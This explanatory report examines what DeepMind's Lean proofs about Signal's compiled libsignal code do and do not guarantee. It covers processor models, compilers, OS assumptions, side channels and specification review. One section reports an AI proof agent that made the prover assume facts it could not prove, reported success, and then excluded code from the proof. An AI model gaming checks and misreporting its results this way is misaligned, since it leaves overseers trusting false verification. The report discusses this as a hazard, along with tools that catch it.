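A 64-bit register holds numbers up to 2^64 − 1, so a larger sum wraps around. For example, adding 1 to 2^64 − 1 gives 0. Suppose a program takes a length from an incoming message, adds 16, and checks that the result fits into a buffer. If an attacker sends the length 2^64 − 8, the sum wraps around to 8 and passes the check. This bug would not show up in a proof that used ordinary whole numbers.

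PC is the program counter, the address of the next instruction. Most instructions move it forward by four bytes. Branch instructions can set it to another address, which lets a program repeat or skip steps.

The third line is just as necessary, because without it nobody could prove that the addition leaves a chain key in another register unchanged. It is also easy to get wrong. The instruction ADDS does the same addition but also sets four flags that later branches can test. The 32-bit version of ADD writes its result into the lower half of a register and sets the upper half to zero, so a definition that left the upper half unchanged would be wrong, even though it looks reasonable.

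A complete semantics also needs a model of memory and a decoder, which works out the instruction from the number. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists another AArch64 model that has separate files for the machine's state, instruction types, decoder, memory and loader.

### DeepMind's AArch64 semantics

EconoTimes counts DeepMind's semantics as part of the text that readers have to trust. Lean's kernel checks the proofs against this semantics but has no reference for checking the semantics itself.

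Neither the abstract of the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues nor the press coverage specifies which instructions the semantics covers or how it treats memory, threads and system calls. They also don't explain where its definitions came from or how they were tested. The paper's sections on machine-code semantics and the trusted computing base may answer these questions.

A processor model needs to cover only the AArch64 instructions that the program can reach. If the program reaches an instruction that the model lacks, the run gets stuck. A strong theorem includes a proof that this never happens, but a weaker one covers only runs that don't get stuck, so a reader has to check which kind DeepMind proved.

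The definitions can come from the manufacturer. Arm publishes a machine-readable description of its architecture, and in 2019 Alasdair Armstrong and colleagues automatically translated a version of it into Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The Ethereum Foundation similarly converts the official Sail description of RISC-V, a different processor architecture, into Lean for one of its projects. Translating an existing description avoids copying errors, but the result is long and hard to read. Handwritten definitions for a few hundred instructions are easier to review, but the person writing them can misread the manual.

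Researchers can also test a semantics by running an instruction on a real chip and in the model with the same random inputs and comparing the results. This finds common mistakes quickly, but it cannot cover every input, because a single 64-bit addition has 2^128 possible input pairs.

The proofs partly test the processor model. If its definition of ADD were badly wrong, the harness would garble its data in the model, and the agents would probably fail to prove that the harness follows the protocol. Mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed if the model omits something that a real chip does or forbids.

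This has happened to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it with random programs and found that it sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted that limit. The proof was valid for the processor described, but no real PowerPC chip could execute the instruction as intended.

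### What a proof about the binary says about the compiler

Chaudhuri and colleagues say they proved libsignal's properties "at the machine-code level." Their abstract does not discuss the compiler, but Leip gives the usual argument for working at this level, that the proof does not rely on bug-free compilers. The theorem is about particular bytes, so it holds whether a compiler or a person produced them.

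Compilers are large programs with bugs of their own. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, some of which silently produced wrong code. A compiler can also be malicious. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to a login program whose source code contains none. If a compiler added a back door to libsignal that made one of DeepMind's theorems false for the resulting binary, no valid proof of that theorem about the binary could exist.

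The disadvantage is that even rebuilding the same source code can require a new proof. A new compiler version or a different optimization setting can put values into different registers or merge two functions. Inserting one instruction moves all the instructions after it and changes the distances stored in branches that jump across it. Antipov notes that DeepMind has not disclosed what the experiment cost, so outsiders cannot estimate how much a new proof for every release would cost.

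A reader can easily check whether a theorem applies to a given file by comparing the file's SHA-256 hash with that of the verified binary. If the hashes match, the two files are the same for all practical purposes.

A verified compiler offers another way to avoid trusting an ordinary one. CompCert has a proof that its assembly output behaves as the C source allows, so programmers can prove properties of the source and carry them over to each new build. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. However, CompCert compiles C, and libsignal is written mainly in Rust.

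### Signal Shot and proofs about source code

Signal Shot starts from the Rust source instead. According to *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), the project will translate that source into Lean with Aeneas, which Son Ho of Microsoft develops and the SymCrypt proofs also use.

Rust functions often change a value in place, whereas Lean functions return a new value. Aeneas converts one style into the other. In simplified form, a function that adds 1 to a 32-bit number becomes:

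```
Rust:  fn bump(n: &mut u32) { *n += 1; }
Lean:  def bump (n : U32) : Result U32 := n + 1
```

"Result" means that the function can fail, which it does here if the sum is too large for 32 bits. With Rust's default settings for release builds, the compiled program doesn't fail in that case, and the sum wraps around to zero instead. If someone proves that the Lean function never fails on the inputs it receives, this difference doesn't matter, because the two versions agree whenever the sum fits.

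A theorem about the Lean version applies to the code running on a phone only if Aeneas and the compiler both translated the code correctly. The Ethereum Foundation lists the same two kinds of assumption for its own project, namely that the tools correctly extract definitions from Rust into Lean and that later processing, such as compilation, does not change their meaning.

Rust makes the translator harder to check. zkSecurity notes that the language's specification is still in development and that, for now, the compiler's behavior defines what a Rust program means. Translator developers therefore have to choose a definition of Rust themselves and have no finished specification to check it against.

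Proofs about source code are easier to reuse than proofs about binaries, though. Signal's Android and iOS apps both use libsignal, and a proof about its Rust code can apply to both despite their different binaries. A new compiler version doesn't invalidate the proof, and when a programmer changes one function, proofs about unrelated functions can stay as they are. For a library that changes as often as libsignal, this may matter more than not having to trust the compiler. A compiler bug could break Signal's secrecy without causing any of its tests to fail, but a programmer's mistake in the next release is more likely.

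The two methods can also be combined. If someone proved that a binary does exactly what the Lean translation does, any theorem about the translation's outputs would carry over to the binary. Neither Aeneas nor the compiler would need to be correct, because the final theorem would be about machine instructions alone. zkSecurity suggests a similar approach that uses a formal semantics of Rust as an intermediate step in proofs about assembly code.

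### The operating system and the loader

A program must make a system call to read a file or obtain more memory. It executes a special instruction that passes control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The description of the processor defines this transfer, but what happens next depends on Linux.

A theorem about a Linux program therefore needs an assumption for each system call the program uses. For reading a file, the assumption could be that the kernel writes at most the requested number of bytes into the buffer, reports how many it wrote, and does not change the rest of the program's memory. A faulty kernel might overwrite a chain key, and a malicious one could send the key to an attacker.

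Before the program's first instruction runs, the loader copies the file's contents into memory, prepares the command-line arguments and sets the program counter to the starting address. If the program uses shared libraries, code from other files also ends up in memory, and the theorem has to cover that code or rest on assumptions about it. Rust programs for Linux usually load the standard C library this way unless the developer chooses otherwise. Published accounts do not specify which option DeepMind's team chose for the harness.

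Zellic, a security company, published its proof about an x86 program in October 2026 with an unusually specific list of assumptions. Its model covers single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. The proof follows the program from the moment the kernel starts it, through the setup of the C library glibc, to its exit. Leip names these conditions, among others:

| Zellic's assumption | What the theorem leaves out |
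|---|---|
| The processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine | Other x86 models, on which glibc may choose different routines |
| The vDSO, a small piece of code that Linux places in a program's memory, is the one on the test system or absent | Systems with a different vDSO |
| The kernel grants every request for memory | Runs in which memory runs out |
| Nothing outside the program interferes with it | A debugger or another program that changes its memory |
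| The user has set no glibc "tunables" | Settings that change how glibc behaves |

The first assumption is strict because glibc selects some of its routines to suit the processor. On Zellic's machine, its string comparison routine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. In musl, a simpler C library, the corresponding routine has 14 instructions on a RISC-V processor, including four jumps.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, built for RISC-V with musl. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc. DeepMind's choice of ARM is closer to real use, since nearly all phones have ARM processors. But DeepMind's theorems may also need an assumption about the exact processor model, because cryptographic code often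 checks whether a chip has AES instructions and uses a different routine if it doesn't.

Zellic's theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck during glibc's setup. It specifies how a run must end only for runs that reach the program's main function, though it also restricts what the program may print before main starts.

DeepMind's theorems need some assumptions of this kind, since their program also runs on Linux. These assumptions may be in a definition rather than among the premises, like the assumption of perfect cryptography in a symbolic theorem. For example, the Lean definition of a system call might allow only well-behaved results.

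Threads would complicate the model further. On an ARM chip, one core's writes to memory can become visible to another core in a different order from the program's. Suppose one thread stores a new key and then sets a flag to mark it as ready. A second thread may read the new flag and still read the old key, unless the program includes an instruction that enforces the order. This cannot happen in a single-threaded model, so a theorem from such a model doesn't automatically cover an app that calls libsignal from several threads.

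### The chip itself

Even a single-threaded program can behave differently on a real chip than in a simple model. *The NX bit is not just about security* (Sonya, 2026) describes a bug in low-level ARM software that sorted a table of machine instructions in memory and later executed them. The software worked in QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, but on a real phone the code that should have changed a register left it unchanged.

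Arm chips keep separate caches for data and instructions. When a program changes an instruction in memory, the instruction cache may still hold the old version. Arm's rules allow this, so the mistake was in the software. A formal model with one memory and no caches would have behaved like QEMU, and someone could have proved the faulty program correct in it.

Ordinary programs rarely change their own instructions, and a proof can establish that a given program never does. The assumption then matters mainly for the kernel, which, after loading a program, must ensure that the processor fetches the right instructions.

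The theorems also assume that the chip has no defects and that its memory keeps what the program stores. Both assumptions can fail. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers for some divisions. Since 2014, researchers have shown that a program can rapidly read rows of memory cells to flip bits in neighboring rows that it isn't allowed to change. No theorem about the harness can rule out this attack, called Rowhammer, because no instruction in the harness causes the change.

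### Side channels

The three-line definition of ADD does not include the instruction's execution time or power use. In a model built from such definitions, two programs that always produce the same outputs are equally secure, even if one takes longer when a secret bit is 1. DeepMind's team therefore had to leave timing and power leaks out of scope.

A timing leak can make Signal's eight-byte authentication tag much easier to forge. A naive program compares a received tag with the correct one byte by byte and stops at the first difference, so it takes slightly longer when the first byte is right. An attacker who can measure this precisely needs at most 256 attempts to find each byte, or 2,048 for the whole tag, whereas blind guessing takes about 2^63 on average.

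A program can compare two eight-byte values by stopping at the first mismatch or, more carefully, by always comparing all eight bytes. Both methods give the same answers, so a theorem about their outputs holds for both. libsignal's source code uses the careful method, but DeepMind's theorems don't depend on this.

Proving how long a program takes is difficult, because the time depends on caches and on whatever else the chip is doing. Researchers usually prove instead that secrets do not affect the things that cause differences in timing. They extend the model with a trace, which records every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. Some models also record the inputs of instructions such as division, whose duration can vary. A program is "constant-time" if two runs x and y that differ only in their secrets always leave the same trace:

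```
If    public inputs of x = public inputs of y,
then  trace of x = trace of y.
```

The naive comparison fails this test because the correct tag, which is secret, determines how many times the loop runs.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library, includes Lean proofs of constant-time behavior. Its developers start with specifications of an algorithm, such as X25519 (the key exchange on Curve25519), and of a processor's instruction set. Language models write the algorithm in assembly. A proof then shows that, on a processor that matches the specification, the assembly code computes the algorithm and is constant-time. The library supports six instruction sets, including 64-bit ARM. Language models also wrote the specifications, which people reviewed because the proofs depend on them.

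Working in assembly prevents a compiler from introducing timing leaks. In 2024 Antoon Purnal found that some versions of the Clang compiler turned branch-free code in Kyber's reference implementation into code with a secret-dependent branch, which let him recover a private key on a laptop within ten minutes. A proof that the source code was constant-time would not have prevented this. DeepMind's team already works with the binary, where such leaks are visible, so it could in principle add a trace to the model and prove further theorems about them.

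Other projects test for timing leaks instead of proving their absence. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that write security software in SPARK, a language designed for verification. SPARK's prover has no built-in check for constant-time behavior, so the project uses TIMECOP and dudect. TIMECOP checks for branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, and dudect measures whether different inputs take different amounts of time. These tools can find a leak, but they can't show that no input causes one.

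A constant-time proof also depends on the trace including everything the chip reveals. In 2024 Boru Chen and colleagues extracted keys from constant-time programs, including an implementation of Kyber, on Apple's M1, a 64-bit ARM processor. To save time, the M1 predicts which data in memory are addresses and fetches what they point to. The programs never used those addresses, so a trace of their own memory accesses would not have shown the leak. The attacker has to run their own software on the same computer.

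## The specifications and the proof checker that must be trusted

A trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. In DeepMind's work, much of it is text that people can read. In their abstract, Chaudhuri and colleagues give a combined count of about 26,000 lines for the specifications and AArch64 semantics. The agents' proofs are about 6.5 million lines, or about 250 times as long.

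| Part | Size | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | about 6.5 million lines | Lean's kernel |
| Specifications and AArch64 semantics | about 26,000 lines | People, with some help from tests |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones and any the authors added | People, using a list that Lean prints on request |
| Lean's kernel | a small program | Other proof checkers |

DeepMind's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri, puts the length of the proofs at "over three million lines" in its page description and at over six million in the passage that Schneier quotes. None of the published accounts explains the difference, but it doesn't affect the theorems, because the kernel has to check every line.

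### Reading six million lines

Nobody will read the proofs because they are too long. In a comment under Schneier's post, Clive Robinson asked, "Who is going to read it all?" He estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines on 350 pages. By that measure, the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks.

Nobody needs to read the proofs, because the kernel checks them. People have to read only the trusted text, which comes to about 900 of Robinson's pages. At 200 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful code review, one person would need 130 hours. The trusted text is also much shorter than the program, which has 140,000 instructions. Other researchers could reuse the processor model for other programs.

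Reviewers can skip the proofs, even though these contain thousands of intermediate statements and definitions that could also be wrong. The kernel rejects a proof that relies on a false intermediate statement, and a strange definition used only inside a proof cannot change what the final theorem means.

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), people wrote a formal version of RFC 8439, the standard for the ChaCha20 cipher and the Poly1305 authentication code. An AI agent then worked on proofs about code that implements the standard. The agent wrote a false intermediate specification, which a machine-checked counterexample exposed, and corrected it without changing the code or the trusted definitions. The agent's proof contains 196 proof functions and an earlier human proof contains 235, with only 88 in common. Readers don't need to examine any of these functions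 to know what the proof establishes.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, two computer scientists, object more broadly to proofs that nobody reads. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued against program verification on the grounds that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read, criticize and reuse its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with AI and released in October. They see three fundamental problems with such proofs, which they call specification, regress and utility.

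In mathematics, people want a proof partly for the understanding it gives them. A Signal user gains nothing from understanding why the program's 90,000th instruction leaves a certain register unchanged, so it matters much less for DeepMind's proofs if no human understands them. But as in mathematics, someone has to make sure that the specifications are right, and there must be some reason to trust the program that checks the proofs.

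### Writing and reviewing the specifications

Five specialists directed the AI agents, according to Antipov. People set the security requirements and approved the formal specifications, which Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped prepare. Only Gemini agents wrote the proofs. Using models from two companies may help detect mistakes made by either one, but both were trained on much of the same published material, which could lead to the same error in interpreting a definition.

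Reviewers have to watch above all for specifications that require too little, because these make the proof easier and cause no failure that would reveal the mistake. If a specification requires something the program doesn't do, the agents will fail to prove it, and the team will look for the reason.

A single word can be enough. Suppose a theorem about forward secrecy should leave out thefts from Bob's phone that happen before his app has processed message m, since such a thief can read m anyway. This is an invented example, not a definition from DeepMind's files:

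```
Meant:    leave out a theft if  it is from Bob  and  it happens before his app processes m
Written:  leave out a theft if  it is from Bob  or   it happens before his app processes m
```

With "or," the theorem would leave out every theft of Bob's keys, even one a year later. It would still be called forward secrecy, but it would guarantee no protection if someone copied Bob's keys after he had read his messages.

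Reviewers can guard against such slips by asking for small test theorems. For example, one could state that the definition covers a theft from Bob a day after his app processes m. This is easy to prove for the intended definition and impossible to prove for the faulty one. The press accounts do not mention whether DeepMind's team wrote such theorems.

After the proofs were complete, the team used its agents to audit them and mark the places that needed a second look from a person. Kohli and Chaudhuri describe the marked part as one percent "of the codebase," and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes it as roughly 1% of the proof. If the percentage refers to lines of Lean, the marked part was about 65,000 of the 6.5 million lines, or two and a half times the length of the trusted text. It must then have included more than the specifications and the processor model.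 Neither account lists its contents.

If an agent chooses which definitions people review, they may never look at a faulty one that it failed to mark. Lean allows a more reliable method, in which a short program starts from a theorem's statement and lists every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly. A reviewer who reads the whole list has seen everything that determines the theorem's meaning. An agent's audit is still useful for deciding which definitions to read most carefully.

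### Keeping agents from changing the question

A team that lets AI agents write proofs also has to make sure the agents prove the approved statement. An agent that can edit the files could weaken a definition, which would change the theorem's meaning but not its name. It could also add an axiom that makes the proof trivial.

AI agents have done similar things. *The Prover Is the Judge*, by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet, describes an agent that could not complete some of the proofs about its implementation of ML-KEM. The agent inserted commands that made the prover assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp noticed this in his review and changed the agent's instructions to forbid it. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof. Philipp could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to stay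 outside the proof.

An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the word "sorry," but Lean then lists an extra axiom for every theorem that depends on the gap. A script can detect and reject these theorems.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call this stage gatekeeping and devote a section of their paper to it. The press coverage does not describe its steps, but public tools for the same purpose show what such a stage can include.

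Reservoir's *SafeVerify* compares a submitted Lean file with a separate file of specifications. It looks for additional axioms and guards against metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can alter Lean's record of what has been defined and proved. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which agents work in isolated folders. The system audits the axioms, arranges a new review, and accepts only one specific version of the proof, so a changed version must be accepted separately.

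Checks like these make it unlikely that a proof agent that cheats or makes mistakes will get a false result accepted, though it can still waste computing time. The checks cannot fix a specification that was already too weak when people approved it.

### The kernel and the axioms

Lean's kernel is small, but it has had bugs. The worst kind is a soundness bug, which allows a proof of a false statement. Lean can derive any statement from a false one, so a soundness bug could in principle allow a "proof" that a program keeps all messages secret even if it sends them unencrypted. In August 2026, Leonardo de Moura published a postmortem on a soundness bug in the kernel.

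Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few such bugs for many years. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and discoveries briefly spiked in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless told to.

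Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) treats Lean code as important evidence despite such bugs, but advises people to run some tests before relying on code that an AI wrote. By mid-November, nobody had yet done this systematically for the Lean code that OpenAI released with its manuscripts.

A standard precaution is to export a finished proof and run it through several checkers. Lean FRO lists nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean, as alternatives to the standard C++ kernel. Different people wrote them, so a programming mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing them. All of them implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could affect them all, but such a flaw is much less likely than a mistake in one program.

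Breitner has also written con-leche, a checker that is itself formally verified. Some other program had to check the proof about con-leche, so the regress that DeMillo and Lipton complain about remains. But each further check makes it harder for a false theorem to be accepted, since several different programs would have to miss the same error.

The press accounts do not mention whether DeepMind's team used a second checker. Even if it didn't, an undetected kernel bug is one of the less worrying possibilities, because the agents would have had to trigger it by accident or look for it. Anyone with the published files and enough computing power can also repeat the check with other software.

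Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof, so they need separate attention. Most of Lean's mathematical library uses three standard axioms, which mathematicians don't regard as a practical concern. But authors can add their own, such as "this encryption scheme is secure." An axiom has much the same logical effect as a premise, but unlike a premise, it doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. Readers therefore have to check both the premises and the axioms to find everything DeepMind's theorems assume about cryptography.

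Lean also lets an author run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the result, instead of having the kernel work through every step. This shortcut is tempting in proofs about machine code, which contain many calculations with 64-bit numbers. It adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base, and its use appears in a theorem's list of axioms. The published accounts do not include that list for DeepMind's theorems, but anyone who builds the project can print it with one command per theorem.

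### Errors that survived other proofs

Philipp's study shows how a proof can succeed even when the program is wrong. His agents wrote cryptographic software together with its specifications. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but the software still contained errors.

One mistake was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum KEM with several parameter sets for different levels of security. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number it sent, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set. All the proofs passed, and so did the official test cases for that set. Only the test cases for the larger sets revealed the mistake.

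The other error was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Each side computes its session keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The handshake still succeeded, but decryption failed when the agent's program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation.

Philipp describes the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. In both cases, though, the prover had shown only that the code was free of certain run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Nobody had tried to prove that the code computed the right result. The two errors are a good reason to ask what was proved when code is called "verified", but they are weaker evidence that a detailed specification will contain mistakes.

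Philipp's agents wrote both the program and the specification, so the same misunderstanding could enter both. This risk is lower for DeepMind's team because it specified a library that already exchanges messages between real phones. If its specification of the handshake had swapped DH1 and DH2 in the formula for SK, the binary would compute a different key from the one in the specification. The agents could not then prove that the two agree, and that failure could expose the mistake.

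The test covers only the parts of a specification that describe what the program does. It doesn't cover the definitions of the attacker, of what the attacker may steal, or of secrecy, because no instruction in libsignal depends on them. If one of those definitions makes security too easy to prove, nothing in the code will reveal the mistake, so reviewers with limited time should check those definitions first.

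In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification, a software verification company, discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 described existing code in Lean and found bugs that led to 16 proposed fixes. They consider this a good way to find bugs, but not a way to show that the code is correct, because the proofs apply to the model's description of the code. DeepMind avoided this particular gap by proving theorems about the binary itself. Tolmach and Klaus also say that when proofs are easy to produce, specification and modeling become the hard part, and this fits DeepMind's project well.

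The label "verified" can cause trouble even among experts, as the dispute over Cryspen's cryptographic libraries shows. Symbolic Software reported six vulnerabilities, including the two in hpke-rs. Cryspen responded with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification, but Symbolic Software says the essay did not acknowledge four of the vulnerabilities. It also says the verified code itself had bugs. This is one side's account, and much of the dispute is about which code the proofs covered.

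Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports a comparison by Nadim Kobeissi, who found the vulnerabilities, between DeepMind's work and the verified cryptographic code published by Amazon's cloud division. Amazon's projects have similar gaps, but Amazon openly states that they cover only parts of its libraries, rechecks the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what has been verified. DeepMind's paper also lists what it leaves out, but its theorems are not rechecked automatically when the code changes.

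Antipov reports that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and mistakes in other researchers' earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of them in Signal's code. He does not name the analysis or say how serious the errors were. The discovery supports using Lean, which requires proof writers to spell out steps that readers of an ordinary proof may skip. It is also a reason for caution about DeepMind's own specifications, because their correctness depends on expert review, which can also miss mistakes.

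### The two restored bugs

The most direct public evidence about the specifications is the test with the two old Signal bugs. According to Antipov's brief description, one bug caused the program to save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when a connection was set up again.

Each bug violated a symbolic theorem, but the press accounts do not identify which one. The short descriptions of the bugs are not enough to infer it, since an insecure saved state could affect secrecy, authentication or recovery after a theft. The paper's section on historical bugs is the place to check.

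Signal's programmers had made both mistakes, so the test is better evidence than one with artificial errors, which researchers might choose because they are easy to detect.

Two cases are too few to estimate how many other bugs the specifications would exclude. If the specifications excluded only half of all serious bugs, two randomly chosen bugs would still both violate them one time in four. To reasonably conclude that the specifications exclude at least 90%, the researchers would need to test about 30 randomly chosen bugs and find that all of them were excluded. They also did not choose the two bugs at random. They may have known about both while writing the specifications, in which case they would have made sure to cover them. The accounts do not make clear whether the team finalized the specifications before selecting the bugs.

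Software engineers use a larger version of this test, called mutation testing. A tool makes hundreds of small changes to a program, such as removing a check or reversing a comparison, and counts how many the tests detect. Using this method on DeepMind's binary would require the agents to prove a violation for each harmful change, which could be expensive. The tool would also make many changes that violate nothing. Even if the agents proved a violation for every harmful change, some definitions would remain untested. The faulty "or" in the invented example would go unnoticed unless one of the changes made the program keep old keys and the test included a later theft from Bob.

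The two bugs also provide no direct evidence about the computational theorems, because the violations were of symbolic theorems. The computational specifications have their own games, exceptions and hardness assumptions, and a mistake in any of these would not have affected this test.

### Checks by outsiders

Signal's staff gave feedback on the methodology, according to *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (Schock, 2026). Their comments are valuable because they know the protocol better than almost anyone. But feedback on a method does not amount to a review of every definition, and Signal has an interest in a favorable result.

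DeepMind has published the specifications and proofs on GitHub. None of the press accounts mentions an independent recheck of the proofs or an outside review of the specifications, but most of them appeared within a week of the announcement, which would have been very early for either. It is not known whether anyone has completed either since.

The Lean community can move quickly when a result attracts enough attention. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people checked it with con-leche and other tools. The same approach would work for the Signal proofs if someone built the project, listed the axioms, ran the exported proofs through other checkers, and confirmed that the program described in the Lean files is identical to the compiled harness.

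Reviewing the specifications would take longer and matter more than reviewing the proof checker. DeepMind's theorems depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, and even specialists define post-compromise security in different ways. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since the nineteenth century. Reviewers of DeepMind's definitions must know both Lean and messaging protocols, and few people do.
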